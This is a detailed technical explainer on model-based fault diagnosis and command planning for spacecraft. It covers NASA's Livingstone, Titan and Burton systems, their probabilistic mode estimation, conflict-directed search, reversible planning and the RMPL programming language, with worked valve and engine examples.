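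It is easy to leave out rules even in a model this small. As printed, the model has no rule for a driver that is on and receives "open", so the driver could end up in any mode after passing the command to its valve. The model also doesn't restrict what a failed driver sends to the valve. *Back to the Future for Consistency-based Trajectory Tracking* (Kurien and Nayak, 2000) supplies the missing rules for a similar driver, which keeps its mode unless a command switches it on or off and sends nothing once it has failed.

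The components share variables, so the driver's cmdout is also the command that the valve receives. All the components make their transitions at the same time. If they changed one at a time, any number of intermediate states could lie between a command and its result, but Livingstone saves time by reasoning only about the current state and the next one. Each rule therefore adds only one notion of time, "in the next state", to ordinary propositional logic.

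### One cycle of mode estimation

Mode estimation uses such a model to work out the likely current modes of all the components. Williams and Nayak called it mode identification. It repeats the same cycle after every command or new set of readings:

1. Start from the states that the machine may be in, and add the command just sent.
2. Propose a transition for each component, either the nominal one or a failure.
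3. Discard every combination of transitions that leads to a state the sensor readings contradict.
4. Rank the remaining combinations by probability.

The ranking is essential because so many possible states remain after step 3. For a simple spacecraft with two engines and their valves, Williams and colleagues counted about a trillion possible states. Sensors can't rule out most of them, because any group of components might have broken in a new way that has not yet produced a symptom.

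The exact way to rank states is to maintain a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the machine could be in. Two equations update it. The first predicts the effect of the command, before the new readings arrive:

> predicted(s′) = Σₛ belief(s) × P(s → s′ given the command)

The second corrects the prediction with the new observation o:

> belief(s′) = predicted(s′) × P(o given s′) / Σᵣ predicted(r) × P(o given r)

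The sum in the second equation runs over all states r and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Williams and colleagues assume that, given the current state, components fail independently, so the probability of a combined transition is the product of the components' probabilities. A fault with many effects, such as a power failure that turns off all the lights, is still a single transition.

The model also determines P(o given s′), the probability of observation o in state s′. Titan, the later program by Williams and colleagues, assigns this probability much as Sherlock weighted diagnoses. It is 1 if the state entails the reading, 0 if the state contradicts it, and 1/n if the state does neither, where n is the number of possible values for the reading. Williams and Nayak had left the last case for further research.

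Suppose an engine receives the command to fire, and an accelerometer should then report thrust. The engine fails with probability 0.01 per step and produces no thrust if it does. The accelerometer fails with probability 0.02 and is then in the unknown mode, so it may report either "thrust" or "zero". Neither recovers from a failure. These numbers are illustrative. The accelerometer reports zero, then zero again at the next step.

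| State | Predicted | P(zero reading) | After one zero | After two zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine firing, accelerometer working | 0.9702 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engine firing, accelerometer failed | 0.0198 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Engine failed, accelerometer working | 0.0098 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.653 |
| Both failed | 0.0002 | 1/2 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

The sensor fault is initially twice as likely as the engine fault, but it produces a zero reading only half the time, so after one reading the two are almost equally likely. The second reading favours the engine fault. The diagnosis matters because a dead engine is a reason to start the backup, whereas the engine should be left alone if the accelerometer is broken.

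The shift towards the engine fault depends on how the model describes a broken sensor. In the unknown mode, a failed accelerometer in effect gives a new random reading at every step, so a run of zeros is unlikely. But a real failed accelerometer might well be stuck at zero. If the model had a "stuck at zero" mode with the same probability of 0.02, the sensor fault would stay about twice as likely as the engine fault however many zeros followed. Telling the two faults apart would then require a different kind of evidence, such as the engine's temperature.

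Livingstone simplifies these equations in several ways. It gives a transition the same probability in every state, so the driver is as likely to fail when it is off as when it is on. It ranks the surviving transitions by their prior probability alone, which in the example would put the sensor fault ahead by two to one. It also works from a description of the machine instead of a list of possible states. For each rule "if A holds now, B holds next", it adds B to the description of the next state if the current description entails A. This never excludes a state the machine could be in, but it can include states that are impossible. For example, if the description is only that the driver is "on or off", it entails neither "on" nor "off". The rules that keep a driver in its present mode then don't apply, so the next mode could be anything, including "failed", even though a driver that was either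 on or off would not have failed without a fault.

### Searching with conflicts

Livingstone treats mode estimation as an optimisation problem so that it can find the most likely transitions without trying them all. Each component is a variable whose values are its possible transitions. A solution must be consistent with the readings, and the best solution is the most probable one. Livingstone searches for it with conflict-directed best-first search, which uses conflicts, as circuit diagnosis does, to skip candidates.

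Adding a thermometer to the engine example shows how the search works. The thermometer should read "hot" when the engine fires, and it has a 0.02 probability of failing. In this case, the accelerometer reads zero and the thermometer reads "cold".

1. The search tests the likeliest candidate, in which nothing fails (probability 0.951). The accelerometer reading contradicts it, and the conflict is {engine fires, accelerometer works}.
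2. The search creates only candidates that change a member of this conflict: "accelerometer failed" (0.0194) and "engine failed" (0.0096). It puts them on an agenda, a list in order of probability. It does not create "thermometer failed", which would leave the conflict in place.
3. It takes "accelerometer failed" from the top of the agenda. The cold thermometer contradicts it, and the new conflict is {engine fires, thermometer works}. The two candidates that resolve this conflict as well are double faults, with probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0002.
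4. The top of the agenda is now "engine failed". It is consistent with both readings, so it is the most probable explanation.

The search tested three of the eight combinations. With more components, it skips many more combinations, because a conflict among three components rules out every candidate that contains it, whatever the other components do. *Mode Estimation and Model-based Diagnosis* (Williams, 2010) works through the same loop for a spacecraft's propulsion system, where the second candidate explains a flow reading of zero but produces another conflict with the pressures and the acceleration.

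Each new candidate differs from the one before it in one component's transition and is no more probable. Williams and Nayak state that this guarantees that the search finds all consistent candidates in order of probability. Their implementation adds at most two candidates to the agenda for each one it removes, so the agenda grows by at most one candidate per test.

Livingstone uses unit propagation, a fast but incomplete method, for the consistency check in each test. It looks for a clause (a statement of the form "this or that or …") in which all parts but one are already false, concludes that the last part must be true, and repeats. This misses some contradictions. For example, the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" cannot all be true, but unit propagation never starts because each clause still has two parts that could be true. Livingstone can therefore accept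 an impossible candidate, though it will not reject a possible one. According to Williams, Titan uses a complete check that tries values systematically when propagation stops.

Titan also replaced the search with conflict-directed A*. A* is a standard method for finding shortest paths, which extends partial paths in order of an optimistic estimate of their total length. *Conflict-Directed A\** (Levine, 2016), an introduction for MIT students, describes the new method as A* that also learns conflicts. In mode estimation, a partial solution fixes only the transitions needed to resolve the conflicts found so far, and the search estimates its probability by assuming that every other component takes its most likely transition. This estimate can be higher than the probability of the finished solution but never lower, so when the first consistent solution reaches the top of the list, no remaining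 solution can be more probable.

The 1996 procedure used a conflict only to choose the successors of the candidate that revealed it. Conflict-directed A* applies each conflict to the rest of the search, so it does not repeat the same contradiction on another branch. Williams and colleagues report that it usually tests fewer than a dozen candidates and spends most of its time on unit propagation, which they sped up about tenfold by reusing conclusions from one candidate when testing the next. Ragno (2002), in *Solving Optimal Satisfiability Problems Through Clause-Directed A*, objected that conflict-directed A* links its A* search only weakly to the consistency check, and proposed another variant.

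### The tests of 1996

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory defined a simulated spacecraft, Newmaap, to test Livingstone together with a planner and an executive. Newmaap was a smaller version of Cassini, the Saturn probe then under construction, and the test covered Cassini's most complex manoeuvre, entering orbit around the planet. Livingstone's model had 11,101 clauses and 80 components. The components had an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 10⁴³ combinations of modes.

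In seven failure scenarios, mode estimation checked between 4 and 16 candidates and took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a Sparc 5, a workstation of the time. It usually kept two explanations because Newmaap, like real spacecraft, had few sensors, since each one adds weight. These figures do not show how often the leading explanation was right. But the combined software brought the simulated spacecraft into orbit within the one-hour window despite at least half a dozen failures, some of them unplanned and caused by bugs in the simulator.

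Williams and Nayak also ran mode estimation on ten standard digital circuits, with 20 random faults for each circuit. Each gate could be working, stuck at 1, stuck at 0 or in the unknown mode. The search stopped after finding ten explanations, or when the next one was a hundred times less likely than the best. These runs used an older machine, the Sparc 2.

| Circuit | Components | Clauses | Candidates checked | Seconds |
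|---|---|---|---|---|
| c17 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0.1 |
| c880 | 383 | 1,112 | 36 | 4.0 |
| c3540 | 1,669 | 4,608 | 140 | 113.3 |
| c7552 | 3,512 | 9,656 | 71 | 61.5 |

The largest circuit has more than 10²¹⁰⁰ combinations of modes, and the search needed 71 candidates to diagnose it. This took about half as long as diagnosing c3540, which has fewer than half as many gates, so a model's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to diagnose.

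The speeds in these results are only of historical interest. Four years later, Kurien and Nayak tested a successor, Livingstone 2, on a 550 MHz Pentium III. They modelled a plant that would make rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere, and chose a fault that had taken the original Livingstone longer to diagnose than any other scenario they had met. Livingstone 2 found all eight explanations in 0.19 seconds. They credit much of the gain to rewriting the software from Lisp in C++. Processors are now far faster, and satisfiability solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of clauses, so by extrapolation a model of Newmaap's size would probably take milliseconds per diagnosis.

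### When the true history is gone

On Deep Space 1, mode estimation and command selection shared a tenth of a 20 MHz processor, and new readings arrived every second. Livingstone therefore extends only a few possible histories at each step and drops the others, although a program with a processor to itself could follow thousands.

Kurien and Nayak show how this can fail, using the example of a driver that controls two valves. To keep the example short, the program follows only one history. At time 0, the computer switches the driver on, but the driver fails. No sensor reveals the failure, so the program keeps the more likely state, "driver on", and drops the true one. At time 1, the computer commands the driver to open the valves, and the program infers that they open. At time 2, the pump starts, and the sensors show pressure at the pump but no flow beyond the valves. A driver failure at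 this point would not close valves that were already open, so the program can only conclude that both valves shut by themselves at the same moment.

If each failure has a probability of 0.01, the true history has a probability of about 0.01 and the program's explanation about 0.0001. With eight valves, the explanation's probability drops to 10⁻¹⁶, and the program would still have to accept it. If the model has no transition for a valve that shuts by itself, the program has no explanation left. Following more histories would solve this case, but Kurien and Nayak point out that for any fraction of the histories, someone can construct an example in which that fraction excludes the true history.

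Dropping unlikely histories matters more when a fault takes longer to show. Kurien and Nayak consider Livingstone's method well suited to most machines, because correct behaviour is far more likely than any failure and sensor readings often reveal a failure as soon as it happens. Williams and colleagues concede that Titan, too, may drop an unlikely history that later evidence would have made likely, but they describe the method as extremely robust in practice on several space systems. The risk is with devices that are idle or have no sensor monitoring them, where a fault can go unnoticed until a later command depends on the device.

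### Livingstone 2 and revising the past

The obvious remedy is to keep the whole history and reconsider it when the readings make no sense. However, *Trajectory Representation*, a set of slides on this problem, points out that if the program adds a full copy of the model for every time step, the model grows linearly with time and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. For Deep Space 1, each copy would have had 13,503 clauses.

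Livingstone 2 keeps much less. It has a variable for each transition that a component might have made, and it replaces probabilities with ranks. Nominal behaviour has rank 0, an ordinary failure rank 1, and less plausible failures higher ranks. The rank of a history is the sum of its failures' ranks. Engineers rarely know the failure rate of a one-off spacecraft part, but they can usually say which of two failures is more plausible. The drawback is that a single history with rank 1 outweighs any number of histories with rank 2, even though the probabilities of those histories could add up to more.

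After each command, the program does the following:

1. It extends the histories it is following, on the assumption that nothing has failed in the latest step.
2. It tests them against the new readings and stores a conflict for each one that fails the test.
3. If any history survives, it keeps the survivors and waits for the next command.
4. If none survives, it raises the permitted rank by one, generates every set of failures of that rank, past or present, that resolves all the stored conflicts, and tests those. It repeats this step until a history survives.

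In the valve example, the conflicts are {driver worked at time 0, valve 1 worked} and {driver worked at time 0, valve 2 worked}. Finding the best history is therefore Reiter's hitting-set problem again, with transitions in place of components. A driver failure resolves both conflicts at rank 1, while failures of both valves have rank 2, so the program revises its estimate of time 0 and concludes that the driver never came on. The program can revise its estimate more than once. If the computer opens only valve 1, and a stuck valve is more likely than a dead driver, the first diagnosis is a stuck valve. When valve 2 then fails to pass any flow, the program changes the diagnosis to a driver failure.

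Two approximations keep the history small. First, the program adds no new variables for a component that no command has affected, because it does not matter exactly when the component failed. In the model of the fuel plant, which starts with 2,933 clauses, each step added only 36 on average. Second, the program discards old readings, and in the tests it kept them for only one step. It may therefore accept a history that a discarded reading would have ruled out, but discarding readings never eliminates the true history, and later readings can still rule out the false one. Kurien and Nayak also proposed merging the distant past into a single variable, but had not tested this.

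The stored conflicts make separate faults quick to diagnose. When a second, unrelated fault appeared in the fuel plant five steps after the first, the program explained the whole history again in 0.08 seconds, less than half the time it had taken for the first fault alone. Repeated faults in the same devices are much harder to diagnose. When the original fault occurred for the fourth time, the program spent 174 seconds generating 2,694 candidates and another 33 seconds finding that all but eight were inconsistent. In an electrical system where one device failed 39 times over 618 steps, the time per diagnosis grew exponentially with the number of failures. This is a serious limitation because it is common for a device to keep failing and recovering.

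### Gradual faults and hybrid estimation

Keeping a history doesn't help if the model's values are too coarse to show that anything is changing. In *Model-based Diagnostics*, Roychoudhury and Daigle (2016) distinguish abrupt faults from incipient ones, which develop slowly. They also distinguish discrete faults, such as a valve that sticks closed, from parametric faults, such as a pipe that clogs. Livingstone's transitions suit faults that are abrupt and discrete, but even an abrupt fault can have gradual symptoms. For example, a tank may take hours to empty after a valve suddenly jams open.

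Suppose a tank should hold 300 kPa, the model counts anything from 280 kPa upwards as "nominal", and a leak lowers the pressure by 1 kPa a minute. For 20 minutes the pressure still counts as nominal. Then the reading changes to "low", and Livingstone searches for a transition that has just happened, although the leak began about 20 minutes earlier. Williams (2010) uses a real leak, on the space shuttle flight STS-93, to argue that diagnosing hidden failures requires a model. The engine was leaking liquid hydrogen, which was its coolant as well as its fuel, so it ran hot and used more oxygen. He lists the symptoms as a high temperature, a low oxygen level and low thrust. The hydrogen level, the most direct evidence of the leak, was only "possibly low".

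Williams and Nayak chose coarse values because a model that distinguishes only "flow" from "no flow" stays correct even if the engineer gets the numbers slightly wrong, and so causes few false alarms. One remedy keeps this advantage by placing monitoring software between the sensors and the model. The monitors track the numbers and report a trend such as "falling" as another qualitative value. After a command, they can also wait for a reading to settle before passing it on.

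Hybrid estimation goes further and puts the numbers into the model. Each mode m has its own equations for the continuous variables x (such as pressure) and the sensor readings y, given the command u:

> xₜ₊₁ = fₘ(xₜ, uₜ) + noise
>
> yₜ = gₘ(xₜ) + noise

The estimator runs a filter, usually a Kalman filter or a variant, for each sequence of modes it is following. The filter predicts the next reading, compares it with the actual one and corrects its estimate of x. The size of the error also measures how well the sequence fits the readings, which replaces the crude choice between 0, 1/n and 1. A sequence that predicts the readings closely gains probability.

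Suppose the sensor noise in the tank example has a standard deviation of 2 kPa, a leak has a prior probability of 0.001, and the readings are exactly 299, 298, 297 kPa and so on. After six readings the pressure is 294 kPa, well inside the nominal range, but the probability of a leak is already about 99 per cent. The qualitative model would not indicate a leak for another quarter of an hour.

This calculation assumes known values for the normal pressure, the noise and the leak rate. If the leak rate is unknown, the filter can estimate it as another continuous variable, but it will need more readings. Wrong values or omissions in the model can cause false alarms. For example, if the pressure in a sound tank also falls by 1 kPa a minute as the tank cools, and the model omits this, the estimator will give a leak the same probability as it would if the tank were leaking.

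Hybrid estimation also has the problem of lost histories. A machine with k modes has kᵗ possible mode sequences after t steps, each with its own filter, so the estimator must drop unlikely sequences or merge similar ones. A filter takes more computation than a consistency check, so the estimator can track fewer histories. The filter also can't predict the readings of a component in the unknown mode, because that mode has no equations. The engineer has to choose a fixed probability for any reading in that mode. If the value is too high, the estimator will attribute ordinary noise to unknown faults, and if it is too low, the estimator will classify a new kind of failure as one of the known modes.

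## Choosing commands that reach a goal state

Mode reconfiguration is the part of the program that chooses commands, for example to restore thrust after mode estimation finds that an engine has failed. It takes the estimated state and a configuration goal, which is a condition on the machine's state such as "the spacecraft has thrust". It then searches for the optimal commands that will achieve the goal if every component responds normally. The goals come from other software, either a planner and an executive or the control program of a model-based program.

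### What makes a set of commands acceptable

In Livingstone, a set of commands has to pass two tests. Let S be the description of the current state, μ the commands and g the goal. As in mode estimation, the program applies the rules whose conditions S and μ together entail, but here it uses only the nominal ones. Let N be the conjunction of their conclusions, and C the constraints that hold in the components' modes. The commands are acceptable if

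> S and μ are consistent with each other, and N and C together entail g.

The second test is stricter than the consistency check in diagnosis. A bulb in the unknown mode can explain a lit lamp, but the program can't rely on that bulb to light the road.

The first test checks for consistency, because a contradiction entails every statement. Suppose the headlight model included the constraint that the switch sends no command while the battery is flat. If the battery is flat and the program considers the command "close the relay", S and μ contradict each other. The program could then prove that the right lamp will be on, and also that it will be off. Williams and Nayak point out that without the consistency test, a program could achieve any goal by making the world inconsistent.

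Each command has a cost, which can reflect the power it uses. Livingstone finds the lowest-cost acceptable set of commands using the same conflict-directed search as in mode estimation, but it searches over commands instead of transitions.

### Latch valves and pyro valves

Williams and Nayak illustrate the choice with Cassini's two main engines. Helium pushes fuel and oxidiser towards the engines, and an engine fires when both liquids reach it. Two kinds of valve control the flow: latch valves, which can open and close repeatedly, and pyro valves, which change state only once and take much more power to fire. At the start, only latch valves block the flow to the left engine, while unfired pyro valves also block the flow to the right engine.

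Suppose that opening a latch valve costs 1 and firing a pyro valve costs 100. With made-up numbers of valves, the options might be:

| Way of producing thrust | Latch valves to open | Pyro valves to fire | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left engine | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Right engine, shortest pyro route | 4 | 2 | 204 |
| Right engine, using extra pyro valves | 2 | 4 | 402 |

The program opens the four latch valves and the left engine fires, but the engine then overheats and fails. The left-engine configuration no longer entails thrust, so the lowest-cost remaining option is to fire two pyro valves and open the latch valves on the right. No rule links an overheated left engine to those two pyro valves. The program prefers firing two pyro valves to firing four only because of the assigned costs. If both kinds of valve had a cost of 1, the two right-hand options would tie at 6, and the program might fire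 two more pyro valves than it needs to.

In the seven failure scenarios of the Newmaap tests, mode reconfiguration checked between 4 and 20 candidates and took 1.6 to 6.1 seconds. With mode estimation included, the total was 3.1 to 11.6 seconds per failure. That was fast enough for a manoeuvre with a one-hour window, but it would have been far too slow for Mars Polar Lander, which had 50 milliseconds to stop its engines after touchdown.

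### Livingstone's one-step limit

Livingstone can send several commands at once, but it only considers commands that achieve the goal in the next state. This keeps the reasoning short but rules out sequences of commands. For example, if a valve's driver is off, the computer has to switch the driver on before the valve can receive the command to open, which takes two steps.

According to Williams and colleagues, Livingstone determined which valves to open and close, then called a routine to open or close each one. They explain that a robust close-valve routine would have to check whether the valve is open and whether its driver is on, and switch the driver on if necessary. If the driver then developed a fault that a reset could clear, the routine would have to reset it before sending "close". Afterwards it would switch the driver off to save power, but only once any other valve on the same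 driver had also changed state. The programmer writing this routine would therefore have to anticipate combinations of events again.

### How Burton finds a sequence

*A Reactive Planner for a Model-based Executive* (Williams and Nayak, 1997) presented Burton, a planner that derives such sequences from the model. Titan later adopted Burton as the second of two stages in mode reconfiguration. First, a goal interpreter chooses a target state that satisfies the configuration goal. Burton then finds the first command of a sequence that leads to that state. In one of Titan's examples, an inlet valve to Engine A has stuck closed. The goal interpreter tests fewer than ten candidates before it finds a target state in which Engine B fires. In that state, the valves still open on Engine A are also closed, to reduce propellant leakage.

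Planning is very hard in general, and Burton is fast only because it requires the model to meet certain conditions:

- Every command variable has an idle value that triggers nothing, and every nominal transition needs a command. A healthy component therefore stays in its mode until the computer changes it.
- The commands for one transition are never a proper subset of the commands for another, so the computer can trigger transitions one at a time.
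- The causal graph has no cycles. This graph has an arrow from one component to another if the second component's transitions depend on the first one's mode, as a valve's depend on its driver.
- Burton may use only reversible transitions, except to repair a failure.

Much of the work takes place in advance. In the model, the valve opens when it receives "open", but the computer can't set the valve's input directly. A compiler replaces this condition with one the computer can act on, namely that the driver is on and the computer sends "open". This step takes exponential time in the worst case, but for a spacecraft model of more than 12,000 clauses it took about 40 seconds on a Sparc 20 workstation.

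The program can then build a lookup table, called a policy, for each component. For the driver and the valve, the main entries are:

| Component | Mode now | Mode wanted | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | off | on | send "on" |
| Driver | on | off | send "off" |
| Driver | resettable | on | send "reset" |
| Driver | resettable | off | send "off" |
| Valve | closed | open | get the driver on, then send "open" |
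| Valve | open | closed | get the driver on, then send "close" |

The order of the goals matters because achieving one can undo another. Suppose the target state is "valve open, driver off", and the valve is closed and the driver is on. If Burton switched the driver off first, it would have to switch it on again to open the valve. Burton therefore deals with effects before their causes, opening the valve before it switches off the driver. It also finishes one goal before it starts the next. The MIT lecture *Goal Regression Planning, Constraint Automata and Causal Graphs* (Williams, 2016) gives the example of two latches that receive data through the same switch. If a planner worked on both at once, they would need the switch in different positions at the same time.

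Here is how Burton closes an open valve whose driver is off, when the driver should also be off at the end:

1. The valve comes first. Its table requires the driver to be on, and the driver's table gives the command "on".
2. The driver switches on but develops a resettable fault. Mode estimation detects this, and Burton looks up the new mode and sends "reset".
3. The driver is now on, so Burton sends "close".
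4. The valve is closed. The only goal left is the driver, and Burton sends "off".

These are the steps of the close-valve routine, but the engineer described only a driver and a valve. If the driver served a second valve that also had to close, Burton would close both before switching the driver off.

Burton computes only the next command, and the average time this takes does not grow with the length of the sequence. The tables stay small because each covers one component, whereas a single table for a whole spacecraft with 80 components would need an entry for each of more than 2⁸⁰ states. If a sequence that meets its conditions exists, Burton will find one, though not necessarily the shortest.

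Williams compares this with a sliding-tile puzzle, where the moves are also reversible but each tile blocks the others. In most engineered machines, commands pass in one direction, from the computer through buses and drivers to the valves, so the causal graph usually has few cycles.

### Commands that cannot be undone

Livingstone searched for commands that would achieve the goal from every likely state. Burton treats the most likely state as the true one, because different states often need different sequences and comparing them would take too long. Williams and Nayak admit that a command suited to the estimated state could damage the machine if the estimate is wrong.

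In the earlier accelerometer example, a failed sensor was only slightly more likely than a failed engine after one reading of zero thrust. A program that acts on the most likely explanation would leave the engine alone for another step. After the second reading, it would switch to the backup engine, with a one in three chance that the first engine had been firing all along. The program could reverse a mistaken switch if the backup is behind latch valves, but not if it is behind pyro valves.

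Before planning, Burton labels each mode that a component can reach reversibly, meaning that the component can get there from its current mode and then return. It allows a transition only if the modes required in other components have this label. Williams and Nayak proved that if each of several goals is reversibly reachable by itself, they are all reachable together. This holds because Burton can achieve the goal furthest downstream and then restore every other component to its starting mode before turning to the next goal. Checking whether a target state is achievable therefore takes one table lookup per goal, and Burton never starts a sequence that leads to a dead end.

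Repairs are an exception, because no command leads back from a working driver to a broken one. Burton may also use a permanent fault. If the goal is an open valve and the valve is stuck open beyond repair, the goal counts as achieved.

Under this rule, Burton would not carry out the Cassini recovery described earlier, because it requires firing two pyro valves. Williams and Nayak leave such decisions to a high-level planner or to human operators, who can consider what the spacecraft will need later. This seems right for a program that plans only for its current goal. But a spacecraft whose only backup engine is behind pyro valves then has to wait for the planner or an operator to decide, possibly in the middle of a burn.

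The guarantee also covers only what the model describes. Burton classifies opening a latch valve as reversible because a command can close it again, but closing it does not recover the propellant that has flowed through. The guarantee does not hold if a real valve tends to jam after a few uses but in the model it can open and close indefinitely.

### Where this approach fails

Components can depend on each other in a cycle, as in Williams's example of a transmitter and its amplifier. The transmitter can switch on or off only while the amplifier is off, and the amplifier can switch on only while the transmitter is on, so no ordering of the two puts effects before causes. Williams merges them into one component with four joint modes, whose table contains the right order of commands. To shut both down, for example, the computer switches the amplifier off first. The table grows quickly as more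 components are merged. Ten components with four modes each have about a million joint modes, and the table needs an entry for each pair of current and wanted modes. Williams suggests storing it as a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of logical functions. The space this saves depends on how regular the table is.

Burton plans as if every command will work. If a command fails, mode estimation reports the new state and Burton plans again. This is reasonable for a valve that responds 99 times out of 100, but it is a poor way to choose between a short sequence that often fails and a longer one that rarely does, because Burton doesn't consider the probability of success. Williams and colleagues note that utility theory could weigh such options, but they considered the computation too slow for a program that has to react immediately. Burton also doesn't send commands just to gain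 information, as the driver of the car did by switching on the fog lamps.

**Deadlines and limited resources.** Burton puts commands in order but doesn't assign them times. On Deep Space 1, a separate planner and scheduler called HSTS turned the mission's goals into timelines that respected limits on time and resources. An executive then broke the timelines down into configuration goals for Livingstone, monitored the time limits, and arranged for a new plan if Livingstone could not achieve a goal. This division keeps Livingstone, the fast part, simple, but the planner needs its own description of the spacecraft, less detailed than one that covers individual valves and drivers.

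### Later planners

*tBurton* (Wang and Williams, 2015) extends Burton's method to handle time. Its example is a projector that has to warm up before use and cool down afterwards, and that shuts down by itself when somebody disconnects the computer. Burton's conditions exclude such a device because it changes mode without a command. tBurton gives each component a clock and can include automatic changes in its plans. For a goal of half an hour of projection, with everything off and disconnected ten minutes later, it plans to connect the computer, switch the projector on and finally disconnect the computer, which makes the projector shut down without a further command.

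tBurton still works from effects to causes and merges components that depend on each other. But it no longer assumes that actions are reversible, so it has to search for a workable order of goals, which Burton could look up. Wang and Williams report that it sped up existing planners on competition problems that divide into separate parts. They also describe the main alternative, timeline planners such as EUROPA and ASPEN, which can express time and resources in detail but have traditionally needed hand-made search rules for each application.

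The planner now in use on Mars, Perseverance's Onboard Planner, handles uncertainty by rescheduling. It took control of the rover in October 2023 (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*) and schedules activities that scientists and engineers request. Like HSTS, it works at a much higher level than individual valves. A rover's use of time and energy is hard to predict, mainly because activities vary in length and temperatures differ from the forecast (JPL, 2024). Operators used to allow for this with generous margins, which left the rover idle. The Onboard Planner instead revises the schedule when an activity fails or ends noticeably early or late. It also decides when the rover sleeps, which JPL (2025) describes as letting the vehicle manage its own energy.

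To save computation, the planner does not move an activity after scheduling it (JPL, 2025). It can therefore miss a schedule that a full search would have found, so the team on Earth has to consider the search order when preparing a day's plan.

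## Programs that state the intended states

Burton can find the commands for a configuration goal, but other software has to supply the goals in a sensible order and change them when something breaks. An engineer could write that software in an ordinary embedded language such as Esterel. Programs in these languages read sensors and set actuators, so the programmer has to work out which readings mean that an engine is firing and which commands will make it fire, under every combination of faults. Spacecraft traditionally run on even simpler command sequences. Ingham (2003) describes these in *Timed Model-based Programming* as lists of timed commands that the flight computer issues without checking their effects.

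Williams and colleagues designed the Reactive Model-Based Programming Language (RMPL) to relieve the programmer of this work. An RMPL program can refer directly to states such as "Engine A is firing", even if no sensor reports that state and no single command produces it. The programmer writes a control program, which describes the states the machine should pass through, and a plant model, which describes the machine's components. In the executive, Titan, a control sequencer steps through the control program and produces configuration goals. A deductive controller then uses the plant model to estimate the current modes and choose commands that achieve those goals, using the methods of the last two sections.

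The control program and the plant model share only the state variables. Ingham contrasts this with the Remote Agent, where the executive's programs had to cover every command that Livingstone might generate. With Titan, an engineer can replace a valve model without changing the control program, provided the states the program uses stay the same.

### Entering orbit with two engines and a camera

The example that Williams and colleagues use is a spacecraft that has to enter orbit around a planet. It has two identical engines and a science camera. The engineer's plan is to heat both engines until they are in standby, and meanwhile to turn the camera off so that the exhaust doesn't contaminate it. One engine then fires, with the other as a backup. In plain pseudocode, the control program is:

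```
1  Run lines 2-9 together until EngineA = Firing or EngineB = Firing
2     EngineA = Standby
3     EngineB = Standby
4     Camera = Off
5     Run lines 6-7 until EngineA = Failed
6        When EngineA = Standby and Camera = Off:
7           EngineA = Firing
8     When EngineA = Failed and EngineB = Standby and Camera = Off:
9        EngineB = Firing
```

Lines 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 are goals, which Titan has to make true. Lines 1, 5, 6 and 8 contain conditions, which Titan only tests. The same statement can be used as either. For example, "EngineA = Firing" is a goal in line 7 and a condition in line 1.

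In the plant model, an engine is off, in standby, firing or failed. At every step, a working engine has a 1 per cent chance of failing. The failed mode serves as the unknown mode.

Without faults, the program runs as follows, assuming that one command is enough to put both engines in standby.

| Step | Estimated state | Active lines | Configuration goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | engines off, camera on | 1–6, 8 | both engines in standby, camera off | Titan turns the camera off, and the shutter sensor reads "closed" |
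| 2 | engines off, camera off | 1–3, 5, 6, 8 | both engines in standby | both engines reach standby |
| 3 onwards | engines in standby, camera off | 1, 5, 7, 8 | Engine A firing | Titan opens the fuel and oxidiser valves, one command at a time |
| End | Engine A firing | none | none | the condition in line 1 ends the program |

Suppose that an inlet valve to Engine A sticks closed during step 3. The accelerometer shows no thrust. Many combinations of stuck valves would explain that, but the flow and pressure readings make the inlet valve the most likely cause. The goal is still "EngineA = Firing", so Titan looks for another way to achieve it, such as repairing the valve. If the valve cannot be repaired, the estimate changes to "EngineA = Failed". Line 5 then cancels line 7, the condition in line 8 becomes true, and line 9 makes "EngineB = Firing" the new goal.

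The programmer specified only that Engine B should take over if Engine A fails, and the control program never mentions a valve. Titan used the plant model to infer that this valve fault amounts to an engine failure. The same two lines of code would also cover a broken valve driver or an engine that fails in an unforeseen way.

But Titan also follows a condition when it is badly chosen. Lines 6 and 8 both require the camera to be off, so if the camera jams in the "on" position, neither engine will ever fire. The condition is meant to keep the camera clean, but here it would make the spacecraft miss its orbit. A human pilot would fire the engine anyway, but the program has no rule that puts the orbit ahead of the camera. The program also ends as soon as an engine fires, so an engine failure a minute into the burn would not trigger the backup unless a larger program kept thrust as a goal. These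 flaws are in a teaching example and are easy to fix, but programmers can still make this kind of mistake when the executive handles the valves and drivers.

### Asking and achieving

Much of RMPL's form comes from concurrent constraint programming, in which a program "tells" constraints to a shared store and "asks" whether the store entails a constraint. Telling makes a constraint true by declaration, which works for a variable in the computer's memory but not for an engine. RMPL therefore replaces "tell" with "achieve", which requests that Titan make the constraint true. In RMPL, "ask" tests whether the plant model and the most likely current state entail a constraint.

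The language has eight basic constructs, which programmers can nest freely. In the table, c is a constraint, and A and B are pieces of program.

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| c | move the plant towards a state that entails c |
| do A maintaining c | run A, and stop once the estimate no longer entails c |
| do A watching c | run A, and stop once the estimate entails c |
| if c thennext A | start A at the next step if the estimate entails c |
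| unless c thennext A | start A at the next step if the estimate does not entail c |
| A, B | run A and B in parallel |
| A; B | run A, then B |
| always A | start A at every step |

Other constructs are combinations of these. The "when" in the orbit program, for example, repeats an "if" test at every step until it succeeds.

Williams and colleagues also wrote an RMPL version of a navigation procedure from Deep Space 1. About once a week, the probe shut down its ion engine, photographed three asteroids and calculated its course error from their positions. The procedure runs inside a "do … watching" construct, which stops it if taking or storing a picture fails. The computer may store a faulty picture and not detect the problem until it processes all three.

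An "unless" instruction runs when its condition is not entailed, whereas an "if not" instruction runs only when the negation of the condition is entailed, the same distinction as in the headlights example. Suppose fuel flows into an engine in its firing mode, but the failed mode doesn't specify whether fuel flows. If the estimate is "EngineA = Failed", then "unless fuel is flowing, start the backup" would start the backup, but "if fuel is not flowing, start the backup" would do nothing, because the estimate doesn't entail that the flow has stopped. Programmers can therefore choose what happens by default when information is missing.

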